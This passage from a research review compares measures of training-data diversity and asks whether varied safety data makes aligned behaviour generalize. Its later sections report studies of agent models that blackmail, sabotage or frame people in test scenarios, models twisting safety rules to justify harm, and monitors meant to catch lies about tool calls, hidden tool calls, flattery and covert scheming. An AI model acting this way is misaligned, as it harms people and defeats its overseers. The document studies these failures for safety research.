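| Vendi score | 0.78 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
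| Pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | −0.07 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.83 |

Each Pearson correlation for five methods uses only five points, so even 0.79 could easily be due to chance. NovelSum still does better than the other measures across the two models. On LLaMA, the other three measures separate bad datasets from good ones but don't help choose among the good ones.

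Differences in quality may also contribute to the headline figure. The datasets in the middle of the range each come from a single collection, and the origin of the responses varies between collections. Dolly's, for example, were written by employees of one company. On Qwen, 10,000 distinct examples from Dolly scored −0.49, slightly worse than 100 examples from the pool, each copied 100 times (−0.43). Yang and colleagues assume that quality is similar across collections, and they used only one dataset from each to limit the problem.

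NovelSum's correlation with performance depends heavily on its settings. Without the proximity weights (α = 0), the correlation on LLaMA falls from 0.97 to 0.55, and with α = 2 it is 0.81. Leaving out density (β = 0) gives 0.91, and doubling its exponent to β = 1 gives 0.76. No setting that Yang and colleagues report does better than the one they chose, but they compared settings on the same LLaMA datasets that produced the 0.97. Some of NovelSum's lead could therefore come from tuning, which the older measures didn't get.

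The Qwen experiment partly answers this objection, because the same settings gave 0.90 with a different model and different embeddings. The best method also changed, from K-means on LLaMA to K-Center-Greedy on Qwen, and NovelSum gave the best method the highest score in each case. Facility location's drop to 0.08 is harder to interpret. On Qwen, it ranked 1,000 random examples copied ten times above 10,000 distinct random examples. The distinct examples should represent the pool at least as well, so there may be an error in those scores.

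Yang and colleagues also used NovelSum to select data, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Their method, NovelSelect, repeatedly adds the example that is most novel relative to those already chosen.

| Selection method (LLaMA) | MT-bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 |
| QDIT | 6.21 | 75.91 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 6.33 | 75.30 |
| K-means | 6.33 | 75.46 |
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 |

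These results are averages of three runs, without error bars. NovelSelect did best on both benchmarks, so maximizing NovelSum seems to produce good training data. But the datasets it selects also have the highest Vendi score, pairwise distance, cluster inertia and radius in the study. So the result supports spreading examples out, but it doesn't show that NovelSum is the right way to measure the spread.

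These results measure general helpfulness as GPT-4 judges it. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses the right requests, and a dataset that improves a model's conversation could leave its refusals unchanged or make them worse.

### Variety in the responses

Most selection methods use the instructions or whole examples, but fine-tuning computes the loss only on the responses. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the instructions and responses separately. They took 117,000 instructions from public datasets, discarded the original responses, and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new ones. Using a single model removes much of the difference in quality that complicates the NovelSum study.

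They controlled diversity at three levels: the number of topic clusters, the number of tags a model assigned to the texts, and the number of distinct tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text). They counted only tokens that occurred between 10 and 500 times, which excludes common words and rare names or typos. For each level they built a series of datasets, usually seven, from the least to the most diverse they could make. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset and compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 means a draw.

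The table shows how many points the fitted score gains between the least and most diverse datasets in each series.

| What varies | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tags of responses | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
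| Tokens in responses | 5.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

Token variety in the responses improved performance most at every size, while token variety in the instructions reduced it. The rows aren't strictly comparable because each series covers only the range its method could reach.

Li and colleagues also applied standard measures to all the datasets of 10,000 examples. The average length of the responses (0.73) and the entropy of their tokens (0.58) correlated most strongly with performance. The entropy correlation rose to 0.62 for datasets of 20,000 examples and 0.76 for 30,000. Average embedding distance between responses correlated negatively with performance (−0.44), which is further reason to distrust pairwise distance.

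Among measures of instruction diversity, self-BLEU had the highest correlation with performance, at 0.42, but the direction of the relationship is unclear. A high self-BLEU means repetition, so a positive correlation would normally mean that repetitive instructions went with better models. Li and colleagues read it as support for diverse instructions, but they don't say they reversed the sign, though they do say so for two other measures.

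One of those two raises a similar doubt. It reports that performance fell as the "Gini index" of the tokens rose, and concludes that flatter distributions are better. But its formula is for the Gini–Simpson index, which is higher for flatter distributions. Perhaps the values reported are the economists' Gini index, which measures inequality and would fit the conclusion. The entropy result doesn't depend on which index was used.

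Token entropy and the type-token ratio both describe vocabulary, but only one tracked performance, and the two studies computed them over different text. Li and colleagues computed token entropy over the pooled tokens of all responses, so a phrase that recurs across thousands of responses lowers the score. Yang and colleagues computed the type-token ratio separately for each example, which can't detect such phrases. The pooled version is more relevant for alignment data because stock refusals repeat across examples rather than within them.

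### Is it only length?

Response length has a correlation of 0.73 with performance but isn't a useful measure of diversity, so a high correlation doesn't show that a measure captures diversity. Long responses can contain more distinct tokens, so selecting for token variety will tend to favour them. A model trained on long responses will probably write longer answers, which a judge may prefer for reasons unrelated to the variety of the training data. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that selected data effectively just by choosing examples with long responses.

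To check whether response length explained the improvement, the researchers built another series of datasets whose responses averaged about 500 tokens. Performance still rose with token variety, much as before. They conclude that length may be incidental rather than the main cause.

The control is good evidence that token variety matters when length is fixed. It doesn't rule out a separate effect of length, which would require varying length while holding variety constant. It also covers only one of the six series, at one size and with one model. When Li and colleagues selected for distinct words instead of tokens, they found no clear improvement. They suggest this is because tokens match how the model processes text, but if variety of vocabulary were the cause, selecting for distinct words should help at least a little.

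The judge is another possible source of bias, because it also wrote all the training responses. Li and colleagues checked this fairly thoroughly. GPT-4 Turbo reversed only 8% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 500 comparisons, and the trend was the same with two other judges. Models trained on more varied responses also did better on MMLU and LiveBench, which have objective answers.

The NovelSum study has no equivalent control. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens, but their results tables don't give the average response length for each selection method. If NovelSelect tends to select long responses, length could explain part of its advantage.

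### Random selection as a baseline

Random selection takes almost no compute and can be hard to beat. On LLaMA, it scored 1.20 in the NovelSum study, ahead of Repr Filter (1.05) and close behind QDIT (1.25), K-Center-Greedy (1.31) and K-means (1.32). But on Qwen it scored 0.87, and all four other methods beat it, with scores from 1.06 to 1.45. Yang and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which selection methods sometimes did worse than random.

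Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, offer an explanation. They fine-tuned two models on between 1% and 75% of three datasets of multiple-choice questions. Choosing the hardest examples, by any of five definitions of difficulty, often did no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they clustered each full dataset and compared its distribution over the clusters, *P*, with that of the selected subset, *Q*, by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

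JSD = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

The KL divergence between a subset and the full dataset is zero if both have exactly the same mix. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Some of this correlation may be due to size, since a subset with 75% of the data has to resemble the whole and also gives the model more to learn from.

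Pandia and colleagues then tried to improve on random selection by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. On the three question datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture that covers many subjects, where a small random sample is less likely to be balanced. Cluster selection beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. With 5% of the data, cluster selection led to a score of 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for random selection, but only 31.8 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 36.5.

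Diversity-based selection therefore seems most useful when the pool is varied but unbalanced. Pandia and colleagues call their goal "coverage", but they measure how closely the selected data resembles the pool. A random sample from an alignment pool with 91% fraud examples would closely resemble the pool, but it would also contain about 91% fraud examples.

### Tests from 2026

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation as high as NovelSum's. Across seven synthetic datasets of grade-school math problems, its diversity score correlated at 0.973 with the accuracy of models fine-tuned on them. A fidelity score, which measures how closely the data resembles a reference set, had no significant correlation with accuracy. These results are limited evidence for choosing a measure because they cover only seven datasets and one kind of task.

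Diversity measures did worse in a broader test. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, compared 18 measures of quality and diversity, including two versions of the Vendi score and several word statistics, but not NovelSum. They fine-tuned three models on public datasets, 8 to 14 in each of six fields, and checked whether each measure predicted the results. No existing measure was reliable across fields. Some correlations changed sign between fields or models, so a developer who relied on such a measure could choose the worse dataset.

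Their own measure did better by comparing a candidate dataset *A* with a reference dataset *B* from the target field:

MMD² = average similarity within *A* + average similarity within *B* − 2 × average similarity between *A* and *B*

The smaller this gap, the better the score. The first term is one divided by the Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2, so the measure rewards diversity, but the last term penalizes examples unlike those in the target field. Averaged over the three models, the score's correlation with performance was 0.68 for general text, 0.72 for science, 0.77 for medicine and 0.86 for mathematics. The correlation was weak for finance and law, where only one candidate came from the right field.

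Unlike in the NovelSum study, most candidates for the specialized fields in this test were general datasets, so a measure could do well just by recognizing which ones were on topic. The test is therefore a fair way to evaluate measures for choosing between public datasets, but a poor way to evaluate how well they compare diversity among datasets with the same purpose. To apply Liang and colleagues' approach to alignment data, a developer would need a reference sample of the situations a deployed model will meet, which is the same information needed to estimate coverage of use.

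## Can a dataset score as diverse and still generalize worse?

A dataset can get a high diversity score from variety that does little to improve the model. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two collections of 100,000 math problems. A language model wrote each problem from a persona (a short description of a person) and a few existing problems, called seeds. One collection used 10,000 personas and 100 seeds, while the other used 100 personas and 10,000 seeds.

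A persona mostly changes the story in a problem. A problem written for a nurse might involve doses and one written for a baker might involve flour, but both could require the same division. More seeds add more kinds of mathematics. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned models on subsets of each collection and tested them on unseen benchmarks.

| | Many personas, few seeds | Few personas, many seeds |
|---|---|---|
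| **10,000 problems** | | |
| Embedding Vendi score | 24.49 | 22.03 |
| G-Vendi score | 51.94 | 63.22 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 38.15 | 54.77 |
| **50,000 problems** | | |
| Embedding Vendi score | 31.16 | 30.79 |
| G-Vendi score | 87.86 | 103.63 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 42.14 | 63.48 |

Each benchmark figure is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference model trained on far more data. At 10,000 problems, the Vendi score computed from embeddings ranked the two collections in the wrong order. At 50,000, the gap between their scores was 0.37, less than the standard deviation across five runs, so the score did not reliably distinguish them. G-Vendi, a Vendi score computed from training gradients, ranked them correctly at both sizes. More data did not make up for the difference, since 50,000 persona-rich problems produced a worse model than 10,000 seed-rich ones.

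The comparison is deliberately uneven, since a generator given only 100 seeds has little mathematics to vary. Jung and colleagues did not test a collection with many seeds and many personas, or report whether the solutions were equally accurate in the two collections they compared. The experiment therefore shows that an embedding score can mislead, but not how often it does or that personas are harmful.

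### Why similar gradients mean similar lessons

During fine-tuning, a model's loss on an example is high if the model gives the desired response a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

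A step that lowers the loss on one example also changes the loss on others. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for a training example *z* and η is the size of the step, then the loss on another example *z*′ falls by approximately

η × *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and problems A, B and C have gradients (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the gradients is 0.96 for A and B, and 0 for A and C. A training step of size 0.1 on A therefore lowers the loss on B by about 0.096 but leaves the loss on C almost unchanged. Training on either A or B gives most of the benefit of training on the other.

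Developers rarely know which problems a model will face. Jung and colleagues reasoned that if the training gradients point in many directions, some of them are likely to help with any given problem. This argument treats all possible test problems as equally likely. G-Vendi turns it into a score in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each response, given its prompt, in a small proxy model. Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters, without training it further.
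2. Scale every gradient to a length of 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Shrink each gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection. Each new number is the sum of all the original entries, after giving each entry a random plus or minus sign.
4. Calculate the Vendi score of the shortened gradients in the usual way, from the entropy of the eigenvalues of their similarity table.

In the two-parameter example, A and B together score 1.10, and A and C score 2.

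Random projection works because the errors from the random signs largely cancel out. With 1,024 numbers, the typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1/√1024, or 0.03. To check whether such errors matter, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, selected the more diverse half of 200,000 documents using 1,024 numbers and again using 17,920. The two selections shared 95.5% of their documents. The projection caps the score at 1,024, although Jung and colleagues describe the score as unbounded.

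A riskier shortcut is to save computation by taking gradients from only the last few layers of the proxy, as Lee and colleagues did. With two layers, the similarities had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those from the full gradients in one proxy, but only 0.26 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Adding a third layer raised the Qwen correlation to 0.92.

### Reasoning or wording?

To see what gradients capture, Jung and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of individual problems. One problem asks how many Pokémon cards three children have, given that Orlando has two more than Jenny and Richard has three times as many as Orlando. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is also about Pokémon cards, while its nearest neighbour by gradient is about lemons but has a similar chain of comparisons between people. This explains how personas can raise an embedding score, since new characters and objects move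 a problem away from its neighbours even if the solution stays the same.

Jung and colleagues conclude that gradients reflect the reasoning a problem requires, but similar wording in the solutions could also explain their examples. The gradient comes from predicting the solution, so shared phrasing should make gradients more similar. The solutions to the Pokémon and lemon problems open with almost the same sentence, about solving the problem step by step from the given information. In another matched pair, both solutions begin with "Given" and later use the phrase "we can calculate". Embedding the solutions alone would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this. The researchers also say that many clusters of gradients are hard to interpret, and that they picked the clear ones as examples.

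Varying the surface form of prompts seems to be a poor substitute for varying their meaning. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) tested an extreme case, splitting the same prompt text into different tokens. This varies the model's input with almost no effort, but the paper concludes that generalization needs prompts with different meanings, which retokenization cannot supply.

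### The study of 300 training runs

The persona comparison involves only two collections, whereas Jung and colleagues tested 300 datasets. They generated 1.5 million examples each for mathematics and for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From these pools they drew datasets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples each for mathematics and 10,000 or 50,000 each for inference, and fine-tuned a model on each dataset.

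Comparing datasets of the same size controls for quantity. To control for quality, the researchers used the same generator and procedure for every example in a pool. This controls for quality better than the NovelSum study did, because some of that study's datasets came from different collections. Subsets can still differ in quality, since a narrow selection could happen to contain more wrong answers.

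Random subsets of a large pool all have similar diversity, so the researchers also built subsets that were unusually diverse or unusually narrow. For diverse subsets, they clustered the pool and drew more evenly from each cluster. For narrow ones, they started with a few examples and kept adding similar ones. They did this with both gradients and embeddings so that both kinds of score would vary widely. They also mixed some of these subsets together.

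They tested each model on seven unseen benchmarks for its task and divided its accuracy on each by the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool. The table shows how well each measure predicted the average ratio, with R² taken from a fitted trend.

| Measure | Math, rank correlation | Math, R² | Inference, rank correlation | Inference, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.791 |
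| Entropy of reasoning skills | 0.812 | 0.706 | – | – |
| Embedding Vendi score | 0.754 | 0.659 | 0.841 | 0.622 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.583 | 0.806 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.736 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.497 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.321 |

The entropy of reasoning skills depends on a list of skills that GPT-4 generated and on a second model's labels for every problem. Average perplexity measures how poorly a small model predicts the text. It is unsuitable as a general measure, because higher values went with better performance on inference but worse on mathematics.

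G-Vendi did best on both tasks, though its lead over the embedding Vendi score on inference is narrow and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The embedding score was usually a reasonable guide, but it failed in the persona comparison because the data had been built to separate variety of story from variety of mathematics. Like the duplicated datasets in the NovelSum study, the deliberately narrow subsets probably inflate the correlations, so 0.9 may overstate how well G-Vendi would rank datasets that are all fairly diverse.

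### When a small diverse dataset beats a large one

On unseen benchmarks, a diverse dataset of 10,000 math problems often beat a less diverse one of 100,000. The large datasets that lost were low in diversity, often because the researchers had filled them with similar problems. At a given level of diversity, larger datasets generally did better, so these results don't give a developer with 100,000 varied problems a reason to discard 90% of them.

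Size mattered more on familiar tests, which came from GSM8K and MATH, the same two sources as the seeds. On these tests, a diverse dataset of 10,000 problems was less likely to beat one of 50,000. Very low diversity still did harm, but among datasets of 100,000 problems with a G-Vendi score above about 40, more diversity did not reliably help. (Like other Vendi scores, G-Vendi rises with dataset size, so this threshold applies only at that size.) A plausible reason is that training on many similar problems helps a model on familiar tests, whereas unfamiliar tests require a wider range of methods.

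Too much diversity can also slow learning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied which facts appeared in which sentence templates, while keeping the frequency of each fact and template roughly constant. The model needed to see enough different combinations to handle unseen ones, but very high diversity could delay when it learned to do so.

### Proxies, students and higher scores

G-Vendi's advantage depends partly on the proxy model. On datasets of 10,000 math problems, its correlation with performance was 0.898 with the original proxy and 0.909 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but 0.772 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a version of the original without instruction tuning. This lowest correlation is close to the one obtained with embeddings on the larger datasets. A developer who chose an unsuitable proxy might therefore gain little from the extra computation.

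The student models, which learned from the data, were also small. Most of the math results come from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Jung and colleagues also trained three students of different families and sizes on five datasets of 10,000 problems. More diverse datasets again led to better performance, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on unseen tests differed by up to 25.4% between datasets. This is encouraging, but five datasets are few, and 8 billion parameters is far below the size of the largest models.

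A stronger test is to raise gradient diversity deliberately and see whether models improve. Jung and colleagues did this by clustering existing examples by gradient, generating new ones, and keeping only those that fell into sparse clusters. A model trained on 515,000 inference examples produced this way averaged 74.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a model trained on 943,000 examples from a mixture of older datasets. The new data also came from a different generator and was filtered for consistent answers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to diversity.

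Lee and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Optimizing G-Vendi directly raised the score of a 500,000-document selection from 315 to about 800. Averaged over ten benchmarks, models pretrained on data chosen this way beat those pretrained on random selections by only 0.4 points for one collection of web text and 0.5 for another. Scores on single benchmarks rose or fell by as much as seven points, so differences this small could be noise. Selecting for quality as well as diversity improved the averages by 1.5 and 1.4 points.

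Embedding scores don't track performance perfectly either. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) increased the variety of problem-solving strategies in its training data. Each increase raised the Vendi score but did not always improve performance, though the best models tended to be trained on the more diverse data.

### Would the result carry over to refusals and values?

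G-Vendi would be as useful for alignment data only if its results held for much larger changes of situation. The "unseen" math benchmarks still consist of math problems, and one of them just adds irrelevant details to grade-school questions. An alignment dataset made of chats may have to prepare a model to work as an agent with tools, the change that exposed the gap in Claude 4's safety training.

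Similar gradients would also have to indicate similar lessons about behaviour, rather than similar wording. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They paired the same four harmful prompts with different kinds of response and compared the resulting gradients in the output layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Response | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient | Length of gradient |
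|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 1.00 | 58.6 |
| Unrelated fixed text | 0.30 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 0.23 | 26.2 |
| Safe response written for each prompt | −0.05 | 7.3 |

Changing only the responses rotated the gradient by almost 90 degrees. G-Vendi should therefore detect variety in responses, which an embedding of the prompts would miss. But the fixed refusal's gradient was slightly more similar to an unrelated text's gradient than to another refusal's. The gradients seem to reflect the form of the response at least as much as its safety content, though the test was very small, with only four prompts and one layer. G-Vendi also discards the gradients' lengths, which differed by a factor of eight.

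A developer could thus raise G-Vendi by rewriting one refusal in many styles without adding a new principle, much as personas raised the embedding score without adding new mathematics. G-Vendi may also miss useful variety in the prompts. If prompts about a thousand different crimes all receive the same refusal, their gradients may be very similar. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single "refusal subspace", a limited set of directions, held 82–89% of the squared length of the combined gradients from harmful prompts. Refusal datasets might therefore differ little in G-Vendi even if they cover very different harms.

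Alignment data also contains deliberate contrasts, for example a dangerous request that the model should refuse and a similar harmless one that it should answer. If two gradients have a similarity of *c*, the eigenvalues of their table are (1 + *c*)/2 and (1 − *c*)/2, so the score is the same for *c* = 1 and *c* = −1. Two examples that push the model in exactly opposite directions would therefore count as duplicates, even though the contrast may be what teaches the model which requests to refuse. Real pairs are unlikely to be exact opposites, but the closer they are to opposite, the more G-Vendi would undervalue them.

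Quality is also harder to hold constant in alignment datasets. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi can't compare datasets from completely different sources, because the correlation appears only when quality is carefully controlled. Their tasks have answers that can be checked, but advice on an ethical problem usually has no answer key. Careless or inconsistent advice could raise the score by producing unusual gradients.

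*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a theoretical reason to think that gradients matter for safety. In its analysis, a model's tendency to lose its safety training depends on how narrow its safe responses are, weighted by a table of gradient similarities. This table is too large to compute for a language model, so the paper's experiments varied the responses without measuring the table.

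As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether G-Vendi predicts how well safety training generalizes. The closest experiment used ordinary training data. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Yeo Jin Jung, Lalchand Pandia and colleagues (2026) adapted the clustering method from *Prismatic Synthesis* to select a quarter of 2,000 medical exam questions, then measured how fine-tuning on that selection affected a model's truthfulness and social bias.

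| Selection method | Change in TruthfulQA score | Change in accuracy on BBQ, a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.069 | −0.026 |
| Gradient-diverse | −0.080 | −0.071 |
| SAFE-DRIFT, which limits changes to chosen behaviours | −0.038 | +0.007 |

Selecting data for gradient diversity did not protect truthfulness or accuracy on the bias test. Accuracy on the bias test fell further than with random selection, while the difference in truthfulness was well within the variation between the three runs. These results are a reason not to assume that diverse data is safe, but they don't show whether diverse *safety* data generalizes better.

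*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) is closer to safety training but measures a different kind of diversity. It trains a model to refuse while interfering with the model's internal activity in ways that make refusal less likely. Training against 64 dissimilar interventions made the model as robust as training against the full set. This suggests that variety can matter more than quantity in refusal training, but it is the interventions that vary, and the result is not evidence about the gradients of the training examples.

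A direct test could copy the persona comparison. One dataset would apply a few principles in many settings, and another would apply many principles in a few settings. The datasets would be the same size, with responses of similar quality and style. Researchers would score both with embeddings and gradients, then test the trained models on principles and settings missing from both datasets. Unlike in mathematics, it isn't obvious which dataset should lead to better generalization.

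## Does more varied safety training make aligned behaviour generalize?

Nobody seems to have tested this, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic have compared safety data that closely resembles an evaluation with data that barely resembles it. Their evaluation used three fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models had already resorted to blackmail in the first. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity to misbehave 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. The researchers then fine-tuned it on several datasets to see which lowered that rate.

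### Practice on the test, or advice about other people's problems

They first trained on situations like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined to do so. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

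Next they changed the responses by adding a passage to the instructions used to generate them. The passage told the model, for instance, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted it before training. The AI in the transcripts still declined the opportunity, but it more often explained its ethical reasons, where before it had tended to ignore the opportunity. With the best of these passages, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

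The most efficient dataset looked quite unlike the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains the trade-offs, and says the grid's operators and leadership should make the decision. Claude uses no tools in these conversations, and its own goals are not at stake.

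| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, opportunity declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, declined with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data thus matched a test-like dataset 28 times its size. In a wider automated audit, the model trained on advice also had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, below the models trained on either amount of test-like data. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models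 differ in many other ways.

These results show that training on data unlike the test can improve behaviour on the test, which is what out-of-distribution generalization requires. They don't show that the advice data was more diverse than the test-like data, because Kutasov and colleagues report no diversity index for either dataset, such as an effective number, a Vendi score or a word statistic. They describe a procedure that should produce variety, in which Claude lists principles drawn from its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), then several types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type. A later step rewrites prompts to remove patterns that recur too often, such as users introducing themselves by name. This is a good way to vary topics and principles, but it doesn't show how varied the finished dataset is.

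### Better answers or more varied ones?

The researchers also removed individual steps from the procedure. Without the step that rewrites the prompts, misbehaviour rose to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final step, in which a fresh copy of Claude rewrites each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as before any training.

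Omitting the final step doesn't change the prompts, so the dataset that led to 19% had the same variety of topics, settings and dilemmas as the one that led to 1%. Any diversity score based on the prompts would be the same for both. Varied prompts were not enough by themselves, and most of the benefit came from something about the responses.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the responses, and they are probably right. But rewriting could also have changed how varied the responses were. It might have made them more varied by replacing general remarks with reasoning specific to each dilemma, or less varied by giving them all the same voice. Scoring the responses for variety before and after the rewrite would show which happened, and would take very little effort.

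### Tools that the model never used

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Their standard safety exercises covered many topics, but nearly all consisted of a harmful request from a user, with a short system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) or none. The researchers kept the user's messages but added definitions of tools the model could call, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable.

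The tools were not useful for any of the requests, and a human user was always present, so the exercises were still quite different from the test. Even so, misbehaviour in the test fell faster during training when the mix included the altered exercises. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" when presenting the results, but substantial in their introduction. They published it as a set of curves.

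This is good evidence that varying the setting helps, because the requests stayed the same. A plausible reason is that a model that has practised refusing only in plain chats can learn to treat having no tools as a condition for behaving well. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the new system prompts also included arguments for complying, which made those exercises harder, and harder exercises might have helped even without more variety. Difficulty and variety are also hard to separate in *TRIDENT*'s ablation on attack styles.

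Besides the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They varied the documents by having Claude propose about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from documents, advice and reinforcement learning add to one another, and the researchers see this as support for diverse training. They may well be right, but each addition also brought more training and new content. The blackmail rate was still falling when the document collection reached 350 million tokens, so quantity accounts for part of the effect.

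### The same data can teach different lessons

A diversity score for a fine-tuning dataset can't fully predict how a model will generalize, because the result also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

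The cheese conversations also illustrate why variety should help. They fit both explanations because they are all about cheese. Adding a preference for a cheap foreign car over an expensive American one would rule out patriotism as the explanation, while adding a thousand more cheeses might not, even if it greatly raised the dataset's effective number of topics.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues expanded a set of five rules for AI behaviour in two ways. One version split each rule into many more specific ones, which covers more cases, and the other explained the reasons behind each rule. They kept the two versions equally long, trained models on documents about each one, and then fine-tuned the models on matching amounts of data. Both versions reduced misbehaviour in agent scenarios like Anthropic's. The researchers also counted how often a model twisted its own safety rules to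 justify doing harm.

| Rulebook | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules, with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules, with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Covering more cases helped, but explaining the rules helped more. Training can use both approaches. The result agrees with the large effect of better reasoning in the advice data, but it covers only one kind of faulty reasoning in two models.

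### Learning from six kinds of failure at once

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of variety on safety classifiers, which read a conversation and judge whether the assistant behaved badly. The researchers built a benchmark called MOOD, whose basic training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Its test sets contain seven kinds of failure that they kept out of the training set, such as lying about a failed tool call, extreme flattery, and scheming to harm the user while avoiding detection. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured what share of the bad ones it caught.

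Adding one kind of failure to the training data sometimes helped a classifier catch another, but this can happen because the two are alike. A classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught 0.6% of the lies about tool calls after the basic training, and 28.4% once it had also trained on conversations in which the assistant hides a tool call. A classifier trained on six kinds of failure will usually do better on a seventh if one of the six resembles it, even if the other five don't help.

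To separate this effect from diversity, Feng and colleagues used the same six datasets in two ways. They trained six classifiers, each on one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They also trained a single classifier on all six kinds together. Both approaches can benefit from a dataset that happens to resemble the seventh kind of failure. If the single classifier still catches more, the gain must come from training on different failures together, for instance because the classifier learns what they have in common.

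With Gemma 2 9B, the single classifier caught 30.7% of the lies about tool calls, barely more than the 28.4% that the six separate classifiers caught together. Similarity between datasets explains almost all of that improvement. For hidden tool calls, however, the single classifier caught 40.7% and the separate ones 23.5%, so in at least 17% of these conversations, the classifier with varied training caught a hidden tool call that all six separate classifiers missed.

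Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from two families. Averaging their published figures over the six models gives the following results.

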